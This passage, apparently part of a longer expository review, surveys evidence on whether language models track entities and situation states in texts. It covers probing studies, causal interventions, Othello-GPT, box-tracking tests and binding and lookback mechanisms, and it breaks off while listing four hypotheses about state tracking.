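# Whether language models build internal models of long structured texts and reason over them

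## What an internal model of a text is, and how one would detect it

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now give these models whole novels, contracts and code repositories and ask questions about them, and the answers are often right. A model may reach a right answer because, while processing the text, it formed an organised representation of what the text describes, such as where each character is, which clause of a contract overrides which, or which function depends on which. Or it may hold little more than the words, and find the passages it needs only when a question arrives.

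An internal model of a text is a representation of the entities, states and relations that the text describes, held in the numbers a network computes while processing the text. The network updates this representation as the text goes on and uses it to answer questions. Whether language models build such representations bears on claims that AI systems can improve themselves, because an AI system that does AI research has to work with large bodies of code and results whose parts depend on one another.

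### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word or a fragment of a rare one. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have more than ten thousand entries in the largest models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in the largest. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes from an input, differ from text to text. Anything a model represents about a story that was not in its training data must therefore be in the activations.

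Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line. Let x stand for the vectors at all positions, h for each attention head in a layer, and m for the small feed-forward network that comes after the heads. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on a paper by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, gives the layer's two steps as x′ = x + Σh(x) and x″ = x′ + m(x′). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a fact written there by an early layer can still be available to a late one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

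Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current position's query vector with the key vectors of other positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors weighted by them. In "Mara opened the box and looked into it", a head at "it" could put most of its weight on "box" and so bring information about the box to the position of "it".

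In the models behind today's chatbots, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activations at a token therefore never change once computed, and the software stores the key and value vectors of all past tokens to avoid recomputing them. In the standard design, this store grows with the text and the model overwrites nothing in it. If a story moves an object, the entries for the sentence that gave its old location stay the same. Any record of the move must be stored at later tokens, and the model must use those entries instead of the outdated ones.

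Experimenters can use the same rule. If the question comes after the story, it cannot influence the activations at the story's tokens, so the model must have computed whatever those activations encode without using the question. Experimenters can't conclude this when the question comes first, because it may have influenced the activations.

The context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once, has grown from a few thousand in early chatbots to a million or more, enough for several long novels. A large window only means that the model can attend to the text. Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, also becomes part of the input. If a model writes "the key is now in the drawer", it can attend to that sentence later, so the fact is in the input as well as in the activations. To find out what the activations alone hold, an experimenter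 has to ask the model to answer without writing intermediate steps.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced the same problem with human readers. According to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), until the early 1980s many and perhaps most cognitive psychologists thought comprehension meant building and retrieving a mental representation of the text itself. Two 1983 books changed that, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Gernsbacher quotes van Dijk and Kintsch's definition of a situation model as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons" and, more generally, of whatever situation the text describes. Johnson-Laird, who used the term "mental models", gave the example of a football game. A model of a game must include the order, places and causes of events, and people with intentions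 who act under the laws of physics and the rules of the sport.

A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows that wording alone does not account for what people remember. Some people heard a sentence in which three turtles sat on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Many of them later wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. People who had heard that the turtles sat beside the log rarely made this mistake, although the wording changed by the same single pronoun. The listeners had evidently stored the scene, which stays the same when the turtles are on the log, because a fish beneath them is also beneath the log.

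Kintsch's theory, as Graesser and Zwaan describe it, separates three levels of representation. The surface code is the exact wording and syntax. The textbase is the meaning of the explicit statements, without their exact wording, plus the few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model represents what the text is about. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with a school text on the heart, which explains that blood flows from the atria to the ventricles through one-way valves. A reader with a correct textbase could recite this and report that the passage was about valves. To work out how the heart behaves, the reader has to combine the sentences with knowledge of how the chambers are arranged. Critics often have this distinction in mind when they say that language models reproduce text fluently without understanding what it describes.

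In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader builds a small model of the current clause and links it to an integrated model of everything read so far, a process they call updating. The links run along five dimensions: time, space, causation, motivation, and the people or objects involved. If Peter takes the lift to see his professor and runs into a friend on the way, the reader keeps the unfinished errand available in memory until Peter reaches the office or gives up.

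People also track texts imperfectly. Zwaan and Radvansky saw no strong evidence that readers follow spatial layout spontaneously, although readers can do so when asked. Zwaan (2015) argues in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* that a shallow understanding is often enough. Losing track of a minor object therefore does not by itself make a language model unlike a human reader.

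Good answers about a long text are reasonable evidence that a person has built a situation model, but much weaker evidence that a transformer has. Graesser and Zwaan note that human readers usually keep the exact wording of only the latest clause, so someone who finishes chapter thirty, closes the book and answers a question about chapter two must have built some representation of the text. A transformer can go back to chapter two because it has the key and value vectors of every token in its window.

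Linguists arrived at a similar but more exact idea in a different way. In the late 1960s, Karttunen's *Discourse Referents* proposed that a machine that reads a text and answers questions about it would need a file with a record for each individual the text mentions. Much of the difficulty is knowing when to open a record. For example, "Bill has a car" opens a record for the car, so "It is black" can follow, but "It is black" makes no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car" because that sentence opens no record. Irene Heim later built a formal theory on the picture of file cards, and Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces this history.

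Hans Kamp's discourse representation theory, from 1981, is close to Heim's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) describes its central object as a mental representation with two parts: a set of discourse referents, which stand for the things under discussion, and a set of conditions on them. "A farmer chased a donkey" yields

[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

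and "He caught it" then adds caught(x, y), once the hearer has matched "he" with x and "it" with y. Formal notation of this sort gives experimenters an answer key. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, use a related notion, the information state: the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. Relative to an information state, any proposition about the entities is true, false or unknown. One can therefore write down, sentence by sentence, what a perfect reader would know, and compare it with what the network's activations hold.

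### Four conditions and one small story

A two-sentence story might read, "A box holds a brass key and nothing else. Mara takes the key out of the box and puts it in the drawer." A reader who has followed the story knows without effort that the box is now empty, although neither sentence states this.

For a language model to have an internal model of this story, four conditions must hold. First, its activations must encode the box's state in a form that some procedure can read out. Second, the model must update that state as the story proceeds, so that the box is encoded as not empty after the first sentence, empty after the second, and not empty again if Mara then drops a coin in. Third, the encoded facts must be consistent. If the activations place the key in both the drawer and the box, or encode the box as empty while the key is still inside, the network represents separate facts about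 the story but not a single situation. Fourth, the model must use the representation, so that its answer depends on what it has encoded about the box.

A network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so evidence for one lends little support to the rest. It might encode the box's state but use other information to answer. It might answer correctly but encode whether the box is empty only after the question is asked. It might keep three objects consistent but fail with thirty.

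Three rival explanations can account for correct answers without an internal model. The first is word association, in which the model answers based on which words tend to occur together, such as "took", "out" and "empty". The second is memory of training texts. The training data may have included this story or a near copy, and for a famous novel it surely included summaries, reviews and study guides. The third is retrieval on demand, in which the model keeps the words available and, only when the question arrives, attends to the relevant sentences and works out the answer.

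Small changes to the story can distinguish between these explanations. Swapping the box and the drawer, so that the key starts in the drawer and ends in the box, keeps the same words but changes the right answer to no. Another change is to replace "key" with an invented word such as "blicket".

| Explanation | Original story (right answer: yes) | Box and drawer exchanged (right answer: no) | "Key" replaced by "blicket" (right answer: yes) | Activations before the question |
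|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | Yes, if the words suggest it | Same answer as for the original | Little better than a guess | No record of whether the box is empty |
| Memorised text | Yes, if a near copy was in training | The copy's answer | Unreliable | Facts of the remembered story |
| Retrieval on demand | Yes | No | Yes | The sentences, with no conclusion drawn |
| Internal model | Yes | No | Yes | The box is empty |

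A real network could mix these explanations. Two simple changes of wording are enough to make association and memory fail. Competent retrieval is harder to tell from an internal model, because the two give the same answers in every version of the story and differ only in the table's last column. Clumsier retrieval is easier to detect, because it would pick the sentence that most closely matches the question, the one in which the box holds a key, and answer no.

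Text length should also matter. A model can easily look up and combine two sentences. But if forty objects move between twenty rooms over a novel and the question is which rooms are now empty, a model that retrieves on demand has to find every relevant move and put the moves in order when it answers. A model that has kept a running record of the objects' locations has much less to do then.

### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

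A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one kind of fact out of a network's activations. Li and colleagues run texts through a language model with its weights frozen and label each proposition as true, false or unknown at that point in the text. They then train the probe on some texts and test it on others. In their notation, the activations E(x) for a text x encode a proposition φ if

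cls(embed(φ), loc(φ, E(x))) = I(φ).

Here embed turns the proposition into a vector, loc picks out the activations at certain tokens (such as those that name the box), cls is the classifier, and I(φ) is the correct truth value. The classifier is deliberately linear, because a more powerful one might work out the truth value from the words even if the network had not.

A probe's score means little without comparisons. Researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or read the box's state from tokens that name something else. They also compare the probe with the guess that nothing has changed since the start. In the texts about beakers of coloured liquid that Li and colleagues used, that guess gets about 63 percent of individual beakers right but no complete set. Results can therefore depend heavily on whether a study counts individual beakers or complete sets.

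Probes can test whether a model encodes information, and whether it updates that information if the researcher applies them at several points in the text. They cannot show that the model uses the information, because it can be present in the activations without affecting the output. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, since the network may store it at another token or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Where the information can be stored also depends on the type of network. Li and colleagues studied BART and T5, whose encoders process a passage in both directions, so the activations at the first mention of a beaker can encode its final contents. A chatbot's network processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the activations at the first mention of the box cannot encode what Mara does to it later.

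Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information it has encoded. The researcher changes some activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, two texts begin with the same beakers, then one empties the first beaker and the other empties the second. The researchers take the activations for the first text and replace the vectors at the words describing the second beaker with those from the other text. No real text produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. If the model uses that information, its next instruction should avoid pouring from either beaker. The model avoided both far more often with the swap than without it. The equivalent for Mara's story would be to take activations from a version in which the box is empty, put them into one in which it is full, and see whether the answer flips.

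A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it can be hard to tell exactly what it proves. The pasted vectors may carry more than the one fact of interest, and a large artificial change can put a network in a state that no text would produce. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its representation of the situation, which is what one would most want to know when a model misreads a contract.

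Behavioural tests use only the model's output. In an explicit test the model writes its answer, while in an implicit test the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to a right and a wrong continuation. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), for example, checks whether a model gives a moved object's final location a higher probability than its starting one. The format matters because a model may have the information and still be poor at answering questions.

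Good behavioural tests control for rival explanations. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) generates new stories from templates, so that no model can have memorised them word for word, and uses nonsense words and improbable objects to weaken the influence of word associations. It also varies how recently the story mentioned the object in question, in case models simply answer with the last thing named.

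Such controls do not rule out retrieval on demand, because an answer does not show when the model worked it out. Psychologists have the same problem with tests given after reading. Kintsch and Rawson warn that people may reconstruct an answer at the time of the test, so researchers also take measurements during reading, such as the time spent on each phrase. The closest equivalent for a language model is a probe on the story's own tokens.

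Probes and interventions require a correct label for every fact they test. Labelling is easy for a short text about a few beakers but nearly impossible for a novel. Behavioural tests examine only the model's answers, so they can run on inputs of any length and on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. As a result, the evidence that could rule out retrieval comes mostly from very short texts, while nearly all the evidence on whole books and repositories is behavioural.

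## Whether a model's activations encode the situation a text describes

The first condition for an internal model of a text is that the network's activations encode the state of the things the text describes. In 2021 Li and colleagues made the first strong claim that language models meet this condition. They tested BART, which has 139 million parameters (the numbers that make up a network's weights), and T5, which has 220 million. Both are small by later standards.

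The texts came from two miniature worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of seven beakers, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. TextWorld is a text adventure game whose transcripts follow a player walking between rooms, opening chests and picking things up. The player may not have explored every room, so some facts about a game are unknown rather than true or false.

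Li and colleagues first trained each network further on such texts to predict the next instruction or the next step of the game. They then froze the weights and trained linear probes. For each beaker, the probe predicted the final contents from the vectors at the words that gave its initial contents. Those vectors can carry information about later instructions because both networks encode a passage in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the two networks and for three comparisons.

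| Basis of the prediction | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, all seven beakers | TextWorld, single items or pairs | TextWorld, complete state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 activations | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART activations | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

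Most of the gain came from the networks' training on ordinary text. Without training on beaker texts, T5's activations still gave the correct state of 74.1 percent of individual beakers. A network trained only on beaker texts gave 62.8 percent, about the same as assuming that the beakers never change.

In Alchemy, the information about a beaker's contents was also mostly in the words for that beaker. A probe that read the words for a different beaker did barely better than naming the most common final state. Location mattered much less in TextWorld, where reading an item's state from mentions of another, randomly chosen item lowered T5's score only from 94.6 to 93.2 percent.

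In the causal intervention, the vectors for a drained second beaker were pasted into the encoding of a text in which only the first beaker is drained. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75.4 percent were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unaltered texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

### How much of the score came from easy cases

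Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined which beakers the probe got right. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 percent of the beakers in the test still had their initial contents. Another 24.9 percent had started with some liquid and were now empty, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to determine. Only the remaining 12.4 percent required combining the initial contents with later instructions. The probe was right on 3.1 percent of these and 86.8 percent of the rest.

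The original error analysis supports the same conclusion. For BART, Li and colleagues found an error rate of 13.3 percent on beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6 percent on beakers that an instruction had changed. Every wrong prediction was either the beaker's initial contents (36.8 percent of errors) or "empty" (63.2 percent). A probe that could only choose between "same as before" and "empty" would make only these two kinds of mistake. The intervention has the same weakness, because it only drained beakers.

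Given this objection, the claim that the probe read out a fully worked-out situation is not justified. The results still support a smaller claim, that the network makes a very simple update. The words that introduce the fourth beaker can encode the fact that it is now empty only if the network has connected a later instruction with the right beaker out of seven.

The linear probe may also have missed some of the information in BART's activations. Li and colleagues replaced it with a complete BART decoder trained to write out the final state, and the share of cases with all seven beakers right rose from 7.6 to 53.5 percent. With a randomly initialised encoder, the decoder never got all seven right. Either BART's activations encoded the final states in a form that no linear classifier can read, or the decoder recovered the text and worked out the states itself.

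An experiment from November 2026 shows that the second possibility is real. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence of simple stories in which people pick things up, carry them between rooms and put them down. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B, a one-directional network with seven billion parameters, like those behind chatbots. A linear probe at the end of each sentence gave the right location 42.0 percent of the time. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1 percent. It estimated where each person was and who held each object, carried both estimates forward from sentence to sentence, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is.

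Liu then gave the same decoder only the input vectors for the words of the current sentence, which carry no information about earlier sentences, and it scored 98.5 percent. The decoder could do all the tracking itself, so its high score with Qwen's activations is not evidence that Qwen did any. The 42.0 percent result does not show that Qwen lacked the information either, because Liu's probes read only the ends of sentences.

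### Boxes, objects and training on code

Kim and Schuster concluded that the beaker texts could not settle the question and designed a behavioural test without the easy cases. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each, and then gives up to twelve operations, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". The model must complete a sentence like "Box 1 contains" with exactly the right set of objects. No operation empties a whole box, so the model cannot use the shortcut that "drain" had allowed. The objects are common nouns in random combinations, so word associations help little.

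Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for each number of operations that had affected the box, since a model can answer correctly about an untouched box just by copying from the text. They compared the models with a fairly strong baseline that guesses up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. So did Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Only GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3, consistently beat the guessing baseline. After seven operations on a box, it still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test, so it was not just filling in a template.

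One variant comes closer to requiring a running record because it adds an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without naming them. A correct answer then depends on what the first box held at that point. GPT-3.5 did better than guessing here too, but its accuracy fell rapidly towards that baseline as the operations accumulated.

Smaller networks could learn the task from examples. T5, which Li and colleagues had probed, reached near-perfect accuracy after training on it. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 on texts with at most two operations, it still got more than 45 percent right on longer ones. The same architecture trained from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty. General training on text had evidently helped T5 learn the task, though it still needed the examples.

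The two known differences between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on a large amount of program code and tuned most versions of it with human feedback. Kim and Schuster tested several versions of both models to separate the effects of these differences. A GPT-3.5 version trained on code but not tuned with human feedback outperformed the GPT-3 versions, including those that OpenAI had tuned. They tentatively suggest that training on code helped because correct code depends on the values of variables. After the lines "x = 3" and "x = x + 2", a network can predict what the program will print only if it encodes that x is now 5. In prose, the next word rarely depends so strictly on the current state of the situation described.

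OpenAI had published little about its training data, so this was indirect evidence. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the test on openly available models, comparing each model with a version trained further on code. Code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It helped the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma only a little. The amount of code may explain some of the difference, since DeepSeek's model was trained on two trillion extra tokens and Llama's on 500 billion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction training, was right on 64.9 percent of the boxes that at least one operation had changed.

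Training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. One 34-billion-parameter model improved from 45.5 to 47.9 percent on changed boxes, and others did not improve at all. Kim and colleagues warn that this comparison is uneven, because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The code comparison is also uneven, because each code model had more training overall than its partner and no model received the same amount of extra ordinary prose.

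In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later looked inside the networks to study how models arrive at their answers about the boxes.

### Othello-GPT

Board games are easier to study than stories because the exact state of the board is known after every move. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, trained language models on lists of chess moves and used the models' predictions to test whether they tracked the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used a simpler game and examined the network's activations.

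In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move therefore changes tiles that its entry in the list of moves does not mention, much as taking the key out of Mara's box leaves the box empty even though no sentence mentions this.

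The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal Othello games. The network received each game only as a sequence of tile names such as "E3", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one of the four opening moves, about a quarter of all games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

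A linear probe for whether each tile was black, white or empty got at least 20 percent of tiles wrong, not much better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe with one additional layer got only 1.7 percent wrong on the trained network but about 25 percent wrong on the random one, so the extra layer could not have worked out the board by itself.

The researchers then edited the activations to change the probe's output for one tile, for example from white to black. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across a thousand positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit, so the network could not have been recalling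 positions from training.

The linear probe had failed because the experimenters had chosen labels that did not match how the network encodes the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both this and whose turn it is, and a linear classifier cannot compute that combination. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6 percent of tiles correctly, while the best linear probe for colour reached 75.0 percent. A linear probe could do poorly on a story for the same reason.

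The new labels also made editing simple. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a tile to the residual stream at each layer to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.02 when they added the "empty" direction to remove a disc.

Othello-GPT seems to use both its internal board and a shortcut to predict legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, halfway through a game, it often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first becomes readable. A cruder rule may be enough when few empty tiles remain and most of them are legal moves. But editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors on average.

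Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment from one small network to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout from lists of moves.

Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a transformer that builds and uses a representation of a situation after being trained only to predict the next token. It is much weaker evidence about what language models do with prose. The legality of every Othello move depends on the board, so training on legal moves rewards representing the board accurately at each step. Most words in a novel can be predicted without knowing where an object such as a key is. Othello also has the same 64 tiles in every game, whereas a story introduces new people and things, refers to them in several ways and leaves much unsaid. Li, Hopkins and colleagues left natural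 language to future work, and Kim and Schuster expressed the same reservation about their result. Success in one artificial domain doesn't guarantee success in another either. Drożdż and Heilbron point to networks that predicted routes through a city almost perfectly even though their internal maps were incoherent.

### Short stories and human readers

The boxes task is in ordinary English, but people would find it hard to do without pen and paper. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that doing it is more like executing a program than reading. Their own test, published in August 2026, uses short stories that people can follow. They gave it to 48 native English speakers and to language models.

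In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where one of the three objects is now. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. People did only the first four levels, because the fourth was already demanding in a pilot. They had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer.

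People's accuracy fell from 87.2 percent at the first level to 65.0 percent at the fourth when they had to supply the location, and from 89.0 to 76.0 percent when they chose between two options. More complex stories are also longer, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the limit seems to have been the number of things people had to keep track of.

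Drożdż and Heilbron tested the models in both formats. For models, the two-choice format was an implicit test with two possible continuations. The character picks up the object from the right place in one and from a wrong place in the other, so guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, reaching human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, stayed near 100 percent at every level in both formats.

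The answer format made a large difference to smaller models. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 52 percentage points when they had to write the answer, but not when they chose between two options. Some of the earlier failures on the boxes task may therefore have come from difficulty giving an answer rather than following the text.

The controls are strong evidence against word association as the explanation. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original when the stories used invented words such as "pothlard" or improbable objects such as a volcano or justice, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower.

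The results are much weaker evidence about retrieval on demand. The evidence is purely behavioural, the stories are only a few sentences long, and in the published examples the description of the last move involving the object always includes where it ends up. A model could therefore answer by finding that move, without keeping a record of anything else. Kim and Schuster ask what a box now contains, which requires combining several operations. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the better results to more natural stories, but an easier question may explain part of the difference.

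In the two-choice format, a model can also sometimes choose correctly just by preferring words that appear in the story, because the wrong continuation in some of the published examples names a container that the story has not mentioned. This matters most for the claim about 410 million parameters, which rests on that format alone. The study also does not establish what role training on code plays, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code.

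Models can fail on other questions about equally short stories. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* uses stories in which two characters move an object one after the other. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could report where the object was at the start and at the end, and who moved it the second time. But the model consistently favoured the wrong character when asked who had put the object in its first location.

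People's scores in the story test are low partly because people often read no more carefully than they need to. Psychologists call this "good-enough" reading, a term Drożdż and Heilbron take from a 2002 work by Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues. A first-level story can be three sentences long: Dora starts tidying her room, puts a book in a basket and stops to check her phone. People still got about one answer in eight wrong at this level. Such a story mentions only one container, so they probably made these mistakes because they weren't paying close attention or ran short of time, not because they had too many objects to track.

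The claim that models exceed human performance also compares two different tasks. People read under time pressure and relied on memory, while the models had the whole story available as they answered. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and they had no trouble with their own boxes task when they could see the description. People who check contracts or programs for a living routinely reread, and neither study measured how well such readers do.

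## Whether the situation is tracked during reading or worked out when a question comes

The second condition for an internal model of a text is that the network updates it during reading. A network that looks up the relevant facts only when a question comes can give the same answers, so researchers have traced which activations an answer depends on and at which words the network computes them. They began with texts that describe a situation that doesn't change.

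### How a model ties an attribute to its owner

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to represent that Thailand goes with Bob rather than Alice, which is the problem of binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark both members of a pair with matching tags. The first person and the first country get one tag, and the second person and the second country get another. If f(a) represents country a by itself and b(k) is the tag for the k-th pair, the activations at the country's name are roughly

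Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k).

The activations at a person's name are a similar sum. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Because the tags are added to the activations, Feng and Steinhardt could swap them by arithmetic. They estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 sample texts, added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model then answered as if the countries had changed places, and its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the people's tags as well cancelled the effect. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

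These tags number the pairs in the order the text introduces them, but they are separate from the words' positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people seemed to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. Tags taken from texts about coloured shapes also worked in the texts about capitals, giving 71 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. However, the same models bound entities differently in one question-answering task.

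Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how attention heads use this kind of information in Llama-7B. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with "Box F contains the". Four groups of heads, 72 in all, produce the answer:

1. At "F" in the list, heads collect information about that clause, including its place in the list.
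2. At "F" in the question, heads look back to the earlier "F" and copy the clause's place.
3. At the final "the", heads fetch this place from the "F" two words before.
4. Also at "the", heads use the place to find "apple" and raise the probability of that word.

The first three steps pass on only a position, and the last step brings in the word "apple". When the researchers replaced the output of every head except these 72 with its average, the model still gave the right answer 66 percent of the time, the same as with all its heads intact. Two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic reached 82 percent, mainly through the same heads, so the extra training had improved a lookup that already existed.

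### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a harder kind of lookup in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories with two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is "unknown" if the character in the question did not see the container being filled.

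The researchers found a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits at a word in the story next to the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, arises when the model processes the question. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward.

Llama-3-70B answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks in a row. While reading, it stores three tags at the word "coffee", one for Carla, one for the cup, and one that marks coffee as the second drink. The question supplies pointers for Carla and the cup, which retrieve the "second drink" tag, and that tag then points to the word "coffee".

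An intervention at the last token confirmed that the model uses the tag before it retrieves the word. The researchers took a second story whose right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story, and copied its activations at the last token into the run on the original story. With activations copied from after layer 56, the model output "tea". With activations from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original one. The last token in those layers therefore encodes which drink to retrieve, but not yet the drink's name.

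Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce this arrangement because nothing indicates which question will follow while a model processes a story, so it is useful to store addresses next to anything that might be asked about. On this account, reading builds something like an index. The index contains more than the words themselves, because it connects Carla, the cup and the coffee, but building it does not require the model to work out any consequences in advance.

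Some of the stories do require an inference. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, it follows that Bob knows what is in the cup. A model with a running record could add this when it reads the sentence. In Llama-3-70B, a third lookback connects the sentence about observing with the words of the question and the answer, and the information that changes the answer appears there only after layer 31. The model seems to apply the sentence when it is asked about Bob.

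The order tag also becomes less exact as the list grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". In lists of twenty groups, the order tag determined the answer almost by itself for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour and often pointed to a neighbouring group.

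Models make up for this with two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, so that "What does Ann love?" leads to the group containing "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. It is needed for questions like "Who loves pie?", because the activations at "Pete" cannot encode the later word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the i-th group:

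Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the order tag, the lexical mechanism and the reflexive mechanism point to. N is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, each w is a weight, and each bracket equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The order tag alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 that comes from treating all groups as equally likely. When the researchers spread the list over 10,000 tokens of filler, the order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, almost disappeared.

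### Four hypotheses about texts that report changes

A lookup is enough as long as nothing moves. In May 2026, Tang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined what happens when objects do move. They used Kim and Schuster's boxes with three kinds of operation: putting an object into a box, removing one, and moving one between boxes. They set out two pairs of competing hypotheses:

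- **H1:** the model keeps a record of all the boxes and updates it while reading.
- **H2:** the model gathers information about one box when the question names that box.
- **H3:** at the end of the question, the model applies the changes to that box in order, from one layer to the next.
- **H4:** at the end of the question, the model combines the changes to that box all at once.

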